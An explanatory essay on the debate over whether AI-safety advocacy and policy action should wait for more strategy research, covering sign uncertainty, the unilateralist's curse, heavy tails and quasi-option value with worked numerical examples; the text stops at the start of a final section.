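# The argument that premature AI safety action does more harm than slow deliberation

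## What is the argument, and what charge does it answer?

People who work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how soon to act on what they already believe. Some of them make the asymmetry argument, which holds that acting too early does more harm than deliberating too long and is harder to undo. It is mostly a reply to the complaint that people who worry about AI write papers when they should be founding organisations, warning the public and getting laws passed. No single author sets out the whole argument. Parts of it appear in essays by people who disagree with one another, and some of the clearest statements come from its opponents.

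### The field and the complaint

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems safer. People in AI governance try to change the behaviour of the companies that build those systems, usually through government laws, standards and agreements. Both groups focus mostly on catastrophes, such as an epidemic that someone engineers with the help of AI, or a system that its makers can no longer control. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

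People in governance also specialize. Some study what policy should be, and others do advocacy, which means persuading the public, officials or legislators to adopt a policy. Strategy research comes before both, at least in principle. It is research into which goals and actions would reduce the risks of advanced AI. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who argued for it at length on behalf of the research group Convergence Analysis, define it more generally as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and place it second in a sequence of four steps. The first is values research, which is about what to care about. Strategy research is then about how to reach the goal that follows, for example how to divide resources among several existential risks. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of the resulting plan, such as building trust between the US and Chinese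 governments over AI. Implementation comes last. They argue that people who skip strategy research still have a strategy, but an unexamined one, such as persuading influential people of whatever seems important.

The charge is that this kind of research has become a substitute for action. Rozendal and colleagues described this as a common criticism of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and granted that it was partly true. They answered with a model of how a field matures. In this model, research at any one level yields little at first because the questions are unclear, then a great deal, and then less again once researchers have either settled the big questions or found them intractable. At that point, effort should move down a level towards tactics and implementation. A field may therefore be doing mostly research because it is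 young.

By its own terms, that answer holds only for a limited time. Convergence Analysis had published it by January 2020, when MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues (2020) followed it up in *Four components of strategy research*. A critic can accept the whole model and say that the time has passed, which is roughly what the later critics do. Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, argues that radical uncertainty suits only the very beginning of a field. He directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, and thinks the central problem is incentives, because executives capture more of the gain from releasing a product early than they bear of the harm if it goes wrong. Research helps people understand such incentives, but changing them takes political work. In the overview of his series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he calls most governance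 research too abstract to be much help, though he does not object to technical research.

Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the charge more sharply. He runs a think tank that meets policymakers, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He wants more research on open questions, such as whether digital minds could be sentient, but he calls further study of risks that people already understand well enough to act on "a form of avoidance".

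### The reply, step by step

The reply begins from sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action makes the outcome better or worse. Suppose campaigners get a government to hold up one leading AI company for a year. If its rivals slow down as well, everybody gains time to make the systems safer, and the risk falls. If the rivals carry on and are less careful, they take the lead, and the risk may rise. Campaigners who are sure that the rivals will slow down, but don't know whether the world gains two months or ten, are uncertain only about the size of the benefit and should still want the delay. If they have no idea what the rivals will do, they are uncertain about the sign, and trying harder doesn't solve the problem, because a more effective campaign does more damage if the delay turns out to be harmful.

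Rozendal and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". Green-Lowe recounts that as late as 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy thought it unclear whether speeding up AI was good or bad.

The argument concerns high-profile actions: visible steps that change how other people, companies or governments behave. Founding an AI lab is one, and so is a campaign to alarm the public, or a law. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

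1. Some high-profile actions are hard to reverse.
2. The sign of those actions is uncertain.
3. The same actions will still be available later.
4. Deliberation improves the chance of getting the sign right.
5. Therefore, deliberate first.

Early mistakes are serious when they are hard to reverse. This usually happens through lock-in, where institutions, reputations or laws form around an early choice and make it hard to change. Such mistakes are likely enough to worry about because it is uncertain whether an action will help or backfire, moving the outcome in the opposite direction from the one intended. If the action can be taken later, waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information is available. If there is a closing window, a period after which the action becomes impossible or stops working, waiting means losing the chance to act effectively. Waiting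 is also pointless unless deliberation teaches something.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because harm can accumulate while an action remains available. A good safety law that takes effect in 2030 may work just as well from then on as one that takes effect in 2027, but it can't prevent an accident in 2028. To conclude that deliberation should come first, the argument also needs an assumption about how much harm will occur during the wait.

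### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest claim is that action can do harm. Hardly anybody denies this, and even Green-Lowe grudgingly concedes that sufficiently clueless or offensive advocacy can have negative value.

A stronger claim is that acting does more harm than delay. A list of blunders can't establish this, because it covers only one side of the comparison. For many people, the answer depends on how dangerous they think AI is. According to Segerie, the commentator Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty policy will lock in a bad frame. Segerie traces the disagreement to the probability of catastrophe. He argues that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of lock-in. If the chance is very small, a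 clumsy law that lasts for decades may be the bigger worry. So two people can agree on everything a law would do and still disagree about whether to wait.

The third claim, a recommendation that research should come first, does not follow even when the comparison favours caution, because there are other ways to be cautious. Green-Lowe suggests that nervous advocates start with less controversial policies, or in state and local politics. Rozendal and colleagues recommend, in a footnote, that current AI policy concentrate on the near and medium term, where it still yields some information and carries much less risk of lasting harm. They also want some resources to go to implementation now, but would put most of the next unit of effort into strategy research.

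### Where the premises appear in print

The premise about irreversibility has the most defenders. Rozendal and colleagues warn that uninformed action on existential risk may backfire catastrophically, in ways that are hard to predict and reverse. For example, approaching the wrong policymakers, or approaching the right ones badly, could make governments less likely to take the subject seriously. Wiblin and Lempel (2018), in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, contrast such work with writing a novel, where the worst result is some wasted time. They argue that the potential harm in a young field can equal or exceed the potential good, and suggest that policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest field they recommend. They cite a media campaign that gives many people their first impression of a subject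 as one example of a step that is hard to reverse.

Wiblin and Lempel also use Bostrom's unilateralist's curse to explain why uncertain judgements so reliably lead to bad actions. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, someone takes it too often, because the most optimistic person decides. But they also worry about discouraging good projects, accept that slow growth has big costs too, and never conclude that research should come first.

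The premise that the action will still be available gets much less defence. Rozendal and colleagues treat it as an open question. They accept that the more one expects something like human-level AI soon, the stronger the case for acting on one's current best guess, and that other people's hard-to-reverse moves, such as premature national AI policies, may force one to act. They remain reluctant to act as if time were short, because alarm without nuance and rushed field-building often seem harmful, and because slower strategies probably have high expected value even after allowing for the chance that time runs out. The first reason has no bearing on how much time there is. The second takes the question into account, but they do not calculate how much the chance of running out of time lowers the expected value.

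Green-Lowe denies the premise. He expects a point of no return after which no plausible political campaign could affect what happens with superintelligence, and he thinks it could come before superintelligence does.

The two sides disagree about how to learn as much as about results. Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy research has been useful before, since it led people to see AI and synthetic biology as possible existential risks. They add that it seldom does direct harm, because its recommendations are general and leave time to catch errors. However, they note that overstating the uncertainty could hold back careful actors while less careful ones take the lead. Green-Lowe replies that some of the missing knowledge is practical, and that nobody learns politics in a library, just as an aspiring paediatrician does not master her craft by publishing articles. He seems right that learning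 to persuade a senator takes practice, but it is less obvious that practice would show whether the senator's bill would lower the risk.

In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) sketches some fifteen outlooks on governing AI in the long term. One of them, which he calls Exploratory, matches this conclusion. He sums it up as "we remain too uncertain to meaningfully or safely act", with research as the remedy. Others on the list include regulating now with future systems in mind, and delaying the most advanced AI or never building it. Maas favours a mixture of approaches and is wary of far-reaching, hard-to-reverse steps on limited information. But if timelines were extremely short and the chances of technical success were reasonable, he would switch to more direct action, including forward-looking regulation.

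### The funders' version

Grantmakers have a shorter form of the argument. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. In a post about the closure, a former employee, writing in a personal capacity, described the reasoning that seemed to make funders wary. On this reasoning, research is safer to fund because the worst likely result is wasted effort, whereas a clumsy campaign might turn AI into a party issue or entrench bad rules. According to the post, few funders opposed advocacy altogether, but many set a quality standard that very few groups could meet.

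This version is less developed than the numbered one. It compares the worst cases of two grants but leaves out whether the chance to legislate will last and whether research will ever show which laws help. A funder could keep applying it for decades, since no research finding would weaken it. It also understates what could be lost by funding research, because if the chance to legislate passes while researchers are preparing their papers, the loss is larger than their salaries.

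The former employee replied that AI was entering politics whether or not safety advocates took part, so their involvement should be compared with a debate that goes on without them. Segerie restates the funders' reasoning and answers that AI policy is already partisan and the regulatory regime already flawed. Both replies reduce the harm that can be blamed on advocates but don't eliminate it, since a partisan issue can become more partisan and a flawed regime can become entrenched.

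### What would test it

The three kinds of high-profile action test different premises. Founding a lab for the sake of safety, as OpenAI's founders said they were doing in 2015, tests the uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm, because a careful lab may also speed up the race it joined to make safer. Public warnings test this too, and also test how long first impressions last. Legislation is the best test of irreversibility, because it shows whether a bad law or a failed bill does lasting damage or whether legislators amend the law and bring back the bill.

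The evidence on the premise about learning is the record of deliberation, especially whether years of strategy research have shown whether anything important does more good than harm. The same years also show which options were lost. How much irreversibility and learning would justify a given delay is partly a mathematical question, which economists studied long before anyone applied it to AI.

A further objection is that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would also establish conclusions that are plainly false or that its own defenders reject. Nearly every visible step in a young field is somewhat hard to reverse and might do more harm than good, and more thought would nearly always help a little. If that is enough to rule a step out, the argument would rule out almost everything, including some of the things its defenders have gone on to do.

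## How can well-meant action do more harm than delay?

Uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm is a reason for caution only if well-meant steps can really go wrong. Wiblin and Lempel describe six ways this can happen in their article for 80,000 Hours. They count a project as harmful if the world ends up worse than it would have been without it. In their example, a first-year medical student starts giving first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The first aid may do some good, but a doctor would have done much more.

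A project can do harm even when its direct effects are good, and the people running it may never find out. Whether it does harm depends on what others would have done without it. If no ambulance is coming and no one else is around, clumsy first aid is the best the patient will get. Acting and holding back both depend on the same guess about what other people will do.

### Fragile fields

Wiblin and Lempel expect most of this harm to occur in what they call fragile fields. A field is fragile when it has no settled reputation or direction, when the people in it can't tell whether they are succeeding, or when experts disagree and outsiders judge the subject by the people involved. It is also fragile when it is in conflict with a group that could exploit its mistakes, or when it involves sensitive information that could do harm if it spread. A field where things are already going unexpectedly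 well is fragile too, because a random shock is more likely to make them worse than better. Wiblin and Lempel don't consider global health fragile, because it is enormous, has an established reputation and often allows people to measure their success.

AI policy met most of these conditions in 2018, but some have weakened since. Wiblin and Lempel say that reputational risk matters much less in a large, established field, and that lock-in isn't a very big concern there. Now that AI is part of ordinary politics, a single group has less power to set the public's lasting impression of it. Feedback is still poor, though, and opponents can still use a safety group's blunders against it. Waiting alone doesn't make a field less fragile, because its reputation and expertise come from people working in it, and some of that work is visible.

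### Six ways of doing accidental harm

The most obvious way to do harm is to make a mistake through inexperience or poor judgement. A newcomer who learns that some technology could serve as a weapon might raise the alarm to prompt policymakers to act, and thereby draw the attention of people who want such a weapon. Wiblin and Lempel also tell the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save lives by washing their hands. Infection rates on his unit fell sharply. But after a series of miscommunications and quarrels, the hospital demoted him, his colleagues abandoned handwashing, and thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right. More research on handwashing would not have saved his campaign, because he already had the medicine right. He needed skill at winning over his colleagues, a kind of practical knowledge that Green-Lowe thinks nobody acquires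 in a library.

A person's mistakes can also damage the reputation of everyone in the same field. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors charged him with fraud the next month. The charity 80,000 Hours calls this a huge setback for the reputation of every area he claimed to want to help, and records in *Our mistakes* that it had held him up as a positive example. But the case is weak evidence that haste does harm, because his promoters misjudged his character, and years of strategy research would probably not have corrected them.

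A less visible form of the same harm fits the asymmetry argument better. Someone with a new idea pitches it to every millionaire who might be interested before thinking through the objections, and comes across as naive. The millionaires say no and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea, even if that person is well prepared.

Three more of the six ways are resource diversion, crowding out and coordination problems. A project can take money and staff that would have done more good elsewhere. It can put off better-qualified people, who assume that someone is already handling the problem. It can also add to the number of people who have to keep one another informed and trust one another. None of these requires a high-profile action. The example given of crowding out is a research programme. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would study how to do the most good with a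 career, it delayed others in the effective altruism movement from starting something similar. A think tank that spends five years studying AI legislation may discourage rivals and absorb scarce staff in the same way. Research can therefore cause these harms as well as action can, so they give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Why early choices persist

The remaining way to do harm is to lock in a bad choice, and 80,000 Hours gives its own history as evidence. When it was new, it promoted earning to give, especially through work in finance. Its staff thought this was a good option but weren't confident it was the best, and they took the chance for easy publicity anyway. The charity has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, but many people still think it is the top recommendation.

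Wiblin and Lempel give several reasons why such choices last. Most people who hear of an organisation give it very little attention, so their first impression rarely changes. Journalists draw on earlier coverage. Names are hard to change, and Wiblin and Lempel say they would struggle to drop the term "effective altruism" even if they decided they disliked it. A group that states its beliefs attracts people who share them, and those people entrench the beliefs further. Managers find it hard to fire colleagues or abandon a strategy, even one they know is bad.

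This is probably the clearest case for the asymmetry argument in the article. The action was visible, the people behind it were unsure of it, and nothing obvious would have stopped them from seeking publicity a year later. The amount of harm is unclear because nobody knows how many people went into the wrong career, how many discovered the charity through the same publicity, or how the alternatives would have turned out.

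Lock-in also preserves good choices. If first impressions of AI risk are hard to change, an accurate warning is worth more before people have made up their minds than after. Lock-in is a reason to wait only if a group expects to choose better later and nobody else will shape first impressions before then. The second condition often holds for a charity describing its own advice, but not for people who worry about AI, because companies, journalists and politicians also talk about the subject.

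### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone, can arise even when no one is selfish or biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) assumes only that each person acts on an honest but fallible estimate of whether a step serves the common good.

A clear historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, partly to hunt them. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives a modern example. One team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. This made the information public, although other researchers might have withheld it because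 of the security risk.

Suppose a step is harmful and each person has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. A person deciding alone will take it 10% of the time. If N people judge independently and any of them can act, the step is avoided only if all N judge correctly, so the chance that someone takes it is 1 − 0.9^N. That is 41% for five people, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. To reduce the chance to 10% for a group of ten, each person would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time. Deliberation might reduce errors that much, but that is a lot to expect.

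The 10% is a placeholder, since the real figure depends on how bad the step is. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate is the true value of the step, V, plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly approves a harmful step is 1 − F(−V)^N. With five people whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, someone takes a step with a true value of −1 about 58% of the time, −2 about 11% of the time, and −3 less than 1% of the time. The curse is therefore worst for steps that are moderately bad compared with the size of people's errors, because hardly anyone approves an obvious disaster.

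The unilateralist's curse matters much for catastrophic steps only if people's errors are also very large, which may well be true of AI. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare, extreme disasters leave little data, so people's conclusions depend heavily on their models and vary widely.

The calculation also assumes that people err independently. If all ten have read the same mistaken report, they will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of a harmful step falls back to 10%. People in AI safety read much of the same material and often know one another. That probably weakens the curse among them, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

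### When anyone can block

Now suppose the step is good but any one of the ten can stop it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The step goes ahead only if nobody makes that mistake, so the group blocks it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call the two cases formally equivalent with the sign reversed. Their example of the second is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can use a veto.

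The table compares ways for ten people to decide whether to take a step. Each person has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the step, whether it is harmful or good. "Almost never" means less than once in a thousand times.

| Who decides | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| Any one person can act | 65% | almost never |
| Any one person can block | almost never | 65% |
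| Three objections block | almost never | 7% |
| Six votes in favour needed | almost never | 0.2% |

Everyone in the table is equally competent, and only the rule for combining their judgements changes. So the curse depends on who decides, and does not by itself favour inaction. A group with enough money can found a lab or launch a public campaign without asking anybody, so these steps belong in the second row. A law usually needs the agreement of several bodies, any of which can stop it. If the members of those bodies are judging the common good, the model predicts too few good laws rather than too many bad ones.

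A single campaign group can make a subject partisan, even though it cannot pass a law alone. In an example from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, nine out of ten organisations rightly conclude that the treatment of AI systems that might have experiences is better kept out of politics for now, but the tenth politicises it anyway.

The remedies don't require years of research. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, or to block alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can share their information and reasoning, mark down their own estimates as a sensible bidder does at an auction, or keep their own opinions and let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this last policy as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in mid-1974,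 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines, less than a year after the pause began.

Wiblin and Lempel suggest a similar rule for individual projects, under which people show their plans to informed colleagues and drop them if a significant minority expects significant harm. Colleagues who merely think the project would be useless don't count toward that minority. If three out of ten is a significant minority, this is the rule in the fourth row of the table, which stops few good projects.

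*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that lowering one's own estimate of an action's value works less well than it sounds. A rational altruist would notice that her choice matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that the others saw something wrong. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back whatever their own impressions, their inaction gives her no evidence, and she has to rely on her own judgement. One stable solution is for each person with a favourable impression to act only some of the time, at random.

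Suppose fifteen scientists must each decide whether to publish the same risky paper. Each has an impression of the paper that is right 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as suppressing a useful one. If the paper is harmful and they simply follow their impressions, at least one of them will publish it about 99% of the time. Under the rational strategy for scientists who decide separately, one with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, but a harmful paper still comes out about 43% of the time. If they talked to one another and took a majority vote, that would fall to less than 2%.

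Armstrong argues that institutions often protect against the curse already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, as with tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

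Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, and presumably most of his colleagues with access to the documents would have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes of people who act alone may be more memorable than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse could have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. It argues that tribal loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress, and anyone who wants inaction should argue from specific harms.

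That seems right as a general rule, but the pressure against acting alone varies widely. People who leak state secrets may face prison, while founders of AI companies can expect funding from investors. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Founders who stand to become rich or famous are likely to be too optimistic, which makes the problem worse than the model predicts.

### Heavy tails

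The asymmetry argument also depends on the harms being large. Many effective altruists believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, call this the Heavy Tail Hypothesis, where the "tail" is the rare, extreme outcomes in the distribution. They argue that the usual reasons for believing it also support a heavy tail of harmful projects, a few of which do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones.

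If a few extreme outcomes account for most of the good and harm that a type of project does, nobody can judge it by its best examples, or even by its typical ones. Imagine a hundred projects, of which 98 do one unit of good each, one does 1,000 units of good and one does 1,200 units of harm. Ninety-nine of them are beneficial, yet the total is −102. If the harmful project had done 800 units of harm instead, the total would be +298. Whether the projects do good overall depends on the two rare outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate.

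This shows that a class of well-meant actions could be harmful on balance, but not that any particular class is. Two of Kokotajlo and Oprea's arguments for the harmful tail have the same limit. One is that someone who takes on a big goal may crowd out a more competent person who would have achieved it, and that this failure would be as large as the success would have been. But when the stakes are equal on both sides, whether to go ahead depends on which result is more likely.

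The other argument is that a project's effect is typically the product of many independent factors, and multiplying such factors tends to produce a few values far larger than the rest. That explains why effects differ so much in size, but not how often they are harmful.

So the paper supports a claim of high variance, not asymmetry. High variance can still justify deliberation, because the more projects differ, the more it is worth finding out which ones help and which ones harm, provided that research can tell them apart. Kokotajlo and Oprea draw the same conclusion, and add that preventing someone else's disastrous project may be one of the best things an altruist can do. But inaction can have a heavy tail too. If AI is as dangerous as many safety researchers think, some of the worst outcomes will come from failing to act.

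The last of the fragile-field conditions, that things are already going well, offers a better basis for asymmetry. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. A step can lower it by at most 5 percentage points but could in principle raise it by 95. At 50% there is as much room for improvement as for damage, and at 80% there is more room for improvement. The room for change doesn't determine how likely a change is, and no single law or campaign would move the risk very far. Still, it helps explain why, as Segerie noticed, people's fear of lock-in depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

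### Looking like a grab for power

A well-judged step can also do harm because of how outsiders react to it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and making grants, and keeping research or model weights (the files others would need to run a system) private. He accepts that nobody gets anything done without some of this, but he thinks the community does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members care so much about effectiveness, feel an unusual urgency and concentrate on elites.

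Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they judge well-meant actions by their effect on the balance of power, and they resist. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) argues that this fear is rational because people who can do very big things very fast, without input from anyone else, have the power to do harm. The reactions Ngo lists include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, disputes about whose values AI systems will follow, and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. He also describes a spiral in which people who think it is their job to ensure that AI goes well try to control others, meet resistance, become more worried and try to gain still more control.

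Most of the activities on Ngo's list are quiet. A group that avoids publicity and cultivates officials in private may feel cautious, but on his account it is doing what outsiders distrust most. He recommends informing the public and working to prevent concentrations of power, since people are less likely to see such work as a bid for control. His argument is therefore more about how to act than when. It also applies to research, since one of his examples is giving grants mainly to people who share one's worries.

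The evidence is thin. He lists reactions without showing that the community's conduct caused them, or how much harm they did. One reader later commented that the post badly underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation in the United States, and that without deep changes to the electoral system, AI safety will become more partisan as it becomes more prominent. If so, much of the backlash results from prominence itself, so tact would not prevent it and a long period of quiet study would only postpone it.

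Ngo himself says that it is easy to overrate the effect of negative publicity, and that trying to avoid it often does more harm than the publicity would. The effective altruism movement may be an example, since its central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, adopted a cautious policy on dealing with journalists. *Revisiting EA's media policy* argues that the policy had no research behind it and led to a high proportion of negative coverage. That is one critic's judgement, and coverage can turn negative for many reasons, but it is plausible that if friendly people decline interviews, journalists will write the story from what unfriendly people tell them. Reputational damage does accumulate, as Ngo also says, and it encourages an "us vs them" attitude that makes it harder to find out what is true.

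He expects struggles over the control of AI to grow and to draw in people who are extremely good at winning them. Strategies that depend on gaining power will therefore become harder to carry out, so a group that wants a say in those decisions loses by waiting. He also expects more people to become worried as AI improves, so a group that needs broad public agreement may find it easier to get later, if there is still time to use it.

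## When is it worth waiting before a step that cannot be undone?

A group that delays a step is betting that it can still take the step later and will know more by then. In the 1970s, economists studying whether governments should develop wild land worked out when that bet is worth making. Their results support the asymmetry argument, but only under conditions that are easier to meet for forests than for AI policy.

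### Quasi-option value

Two papers from 1974 began this work. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered natural areas whose future value is unknown. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who follows ordinary cost-benefit analysis works out the average benefit of building and of preserving, and picks the larger. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that she will tend to develop too much, even if she is indifferent to risk, because she ignores the chance of learning more before deciding.

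In the simplest version, a government can clear a forest now, or keep it and decide again in a second period. It knows what crops from the land would be worth but not the value of the forest. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, mention a wild relative of corn that was found in a remote part of Mexico just as the area was due for development. The plant grows back every year, so a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, a figure they call highly conjectural. If the government clears the forest at once, a discovery like that comes too late. If it waits, it can keep the forest if something valuable turns up and clear it if nothing does. Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to use what people learn during the delay.

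Waiting has quasi-option value only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. If a government deciding whether to clear a forest faced no uncertainty, it would have nothing to learn by waiting. If it could bring the forest back after a discovery, it could clear it now. If it learned nothing while it waited, it would face the same choice next period with the same information. The OECD, in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce people's ignorance.

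In Fisher and Krutilla's proof, A is the value of the forest in the second period and B is the value of the cleared land. A government that chooses after learning A and B gets E[max(A, B)] on average, while one that has to choose beforehand gets max(E[A], E[B]). The first amount is never smaller than the second, so the prospect of learning can only add to the value of keeping the forest. It adds nothing to the value of clearing the forest now, because that leaves no choice to make later.

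The proof relies on assumptions that suit forests. Benefits rise in proportion to the area cleared, so the best choice is to clear all of it or none. Learning doesn't depend on clearing, since researchers study wild plants best while the plants are still there. Fisher and Krutilla call this a "very important assumption", and admit that if people could learn only by developing some land, developing some might be right even if it turned out to be a mistake. The proof also assumes that the government will still be able to clear the forest next period, whereas a campaign group can't be sure that a law it could win now will still be possible later.

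### A worked example

Suppose a safety group is considering an irreversible, high-profile action, such as a campaign for a particular law. The group thinks the action has a 60% chance of being right. It is worth +100 if right and −120 if wrong, in whatever unit the group uses for good and harm.

- Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 60 − 48 = 12.
- Never acting is worth 0.

If the choice were now or never, the group should act. Acting breaks even when the chance of being right is 120/220, or about 55%.

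Now suppose the group can first do some research that will end in a yes or a no. Whether the step is right or wrong, the answer is correct 70% of the time. If the group acts only on a yes, the calculation is:

- The step is right and the answer is yes: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- The step is wrong and the answer is yes: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.
- Acting on a yes is worth 0.42 × 100 − 0.12 × 120 = 42 − 14.4 = 27.6.

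If the answer is no, acting would be worth 0.18 × 100 − 0.28 × 120 = −15.6, so the group drops the idea. Waiting is worth more than acting now, 27.6 compared with 12, only because it avoids that loss of 15.6.

The 27.6 is available only if the group can still act when the research is finished. Let q be the chance that it can. The group gets nothing if it can no longer act, so waiting is worth 27.6 × q. Acting now is worth 12, so waiting is better if q is more than 12/27.6, or about 0.43. This threshold depends heavily on how good the research is.

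| How often the research is correct | Value of waiting if the step is sure to stay open | Waiting wins if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 (the answer changes nothing) | never |
| 60% | 0.36 × 100 − 0.16 × 120 = 16.8 | 12/16.8 = 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.42 × 100 − 0.12 × 120 = 27.6 | 12/27.6 = 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.54 × 100 − 0.04 × 120 = 49.2 | 12/49.2 = 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.60 × 100 = 60 | 12/60 = 0.20 |

Research that is correct 50% of the time is no better than tossing a coin. Acting after a yes contributes 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 120 = 6 to the expected value, and acting after a no contributes the same. The group therefore acts whatever the answer is, and its expected value is 12 multiplied by the chance that it can still act. Even infallible research wouldn't justify the wait if the group had less than a 20% chance of being able to use the result.

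A more confident group has less to gain from the same research. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the step is right, the sums are:

- Acting now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 120 = 80 − 24 = 56.
- After a yes, acting is worth 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 120 = 48.8.
- After a no, acting is worth 0.24 × 100 − 0.14 × 120 = 7.2.

Acting is still worthwhile after a no, so the group will act whichever answer it gets. The values of the two answers add up to 56, the same as acting at once, and waiting is worth 56 × q. Since the research doesn't change the decision, waiting only loses value. A no would give the group reason not to act only if the research were correct more than about 77% of the time.

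Waiting looks much better when the step is only just worth taking. If the loss from being wrong were 140 instead of 120, acting now would be worth 60 − 56 = 4 and waiting would be worth 42 − 16.8 = 25.2 times q, so a q of 0.16 would be enough to justify waiting. If the loss were still 120 but the group thought the chance of being right was only 50%, acting now would be worth −10. The group would hold back anyway, so it would lose no opportunity by doing the research. The dispute over waiting therefore concerns steps that already look good on balance, since someone who expects a campaign to do more harm than good doesn't need option value to oppose it.

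### A positive option value can still be a reason to act

Waiting can preserve option value and still be worse than acting now, so saying that it preserves option value shouldn't end a discussion, though it often does. Suppose q is 0.3 in the example and the research is correct 70% of the time. Waiting for the research is then worth 15.6 × 0.3 = 4.7 more than waiting without learning anything. This gain, the quasi-option value, is positive, but waiting is worth only 27.6 × 0.3 = 8.3 in total, while acting now is worth 12.

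*Option value*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, distinguishes the two measures. Quasi-option value is what someone who has already decided to wait gains from learning, and it is never negative. Real option value, a term from the study of business investment, is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now. In this example it is 8.3 − 12 = −3.7, so acting now is better. Only real option value settles whether to wait, so someone who claims that delay has option value has not yet given a reason to delay.

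People can also count the same benefit twice. The OECD warns against adding quasi-option value to the other benefits as if it were separate. It is what people gain by deciding well, so anyone who has properly compared waiting with acting has already included it. In the example, the 27.6 includes the 15.6.

Quasi-option value is also not necessarily large. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the rest of the world benefits from the trees. The OECD adds that there are too few such studies to know whether this is typical. For AI, the equivalent question is how good or bad the step is likely to be. A small change in that estimate can matter more than any refinement about options, as the effect of moving from −120 to −140 suggests.

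### How close is the argument to a tautology?

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) applied this reasoning to the effective altruism movement's own choices, such as allying with a political party, growing much larger or relaxing its standards of honesty. Each is easier to do than to undo. If the movement stays apolitical, it can still ally with a party when a good opportunity comes along, but after doing so it can't easily go back to recruiting from all sides.

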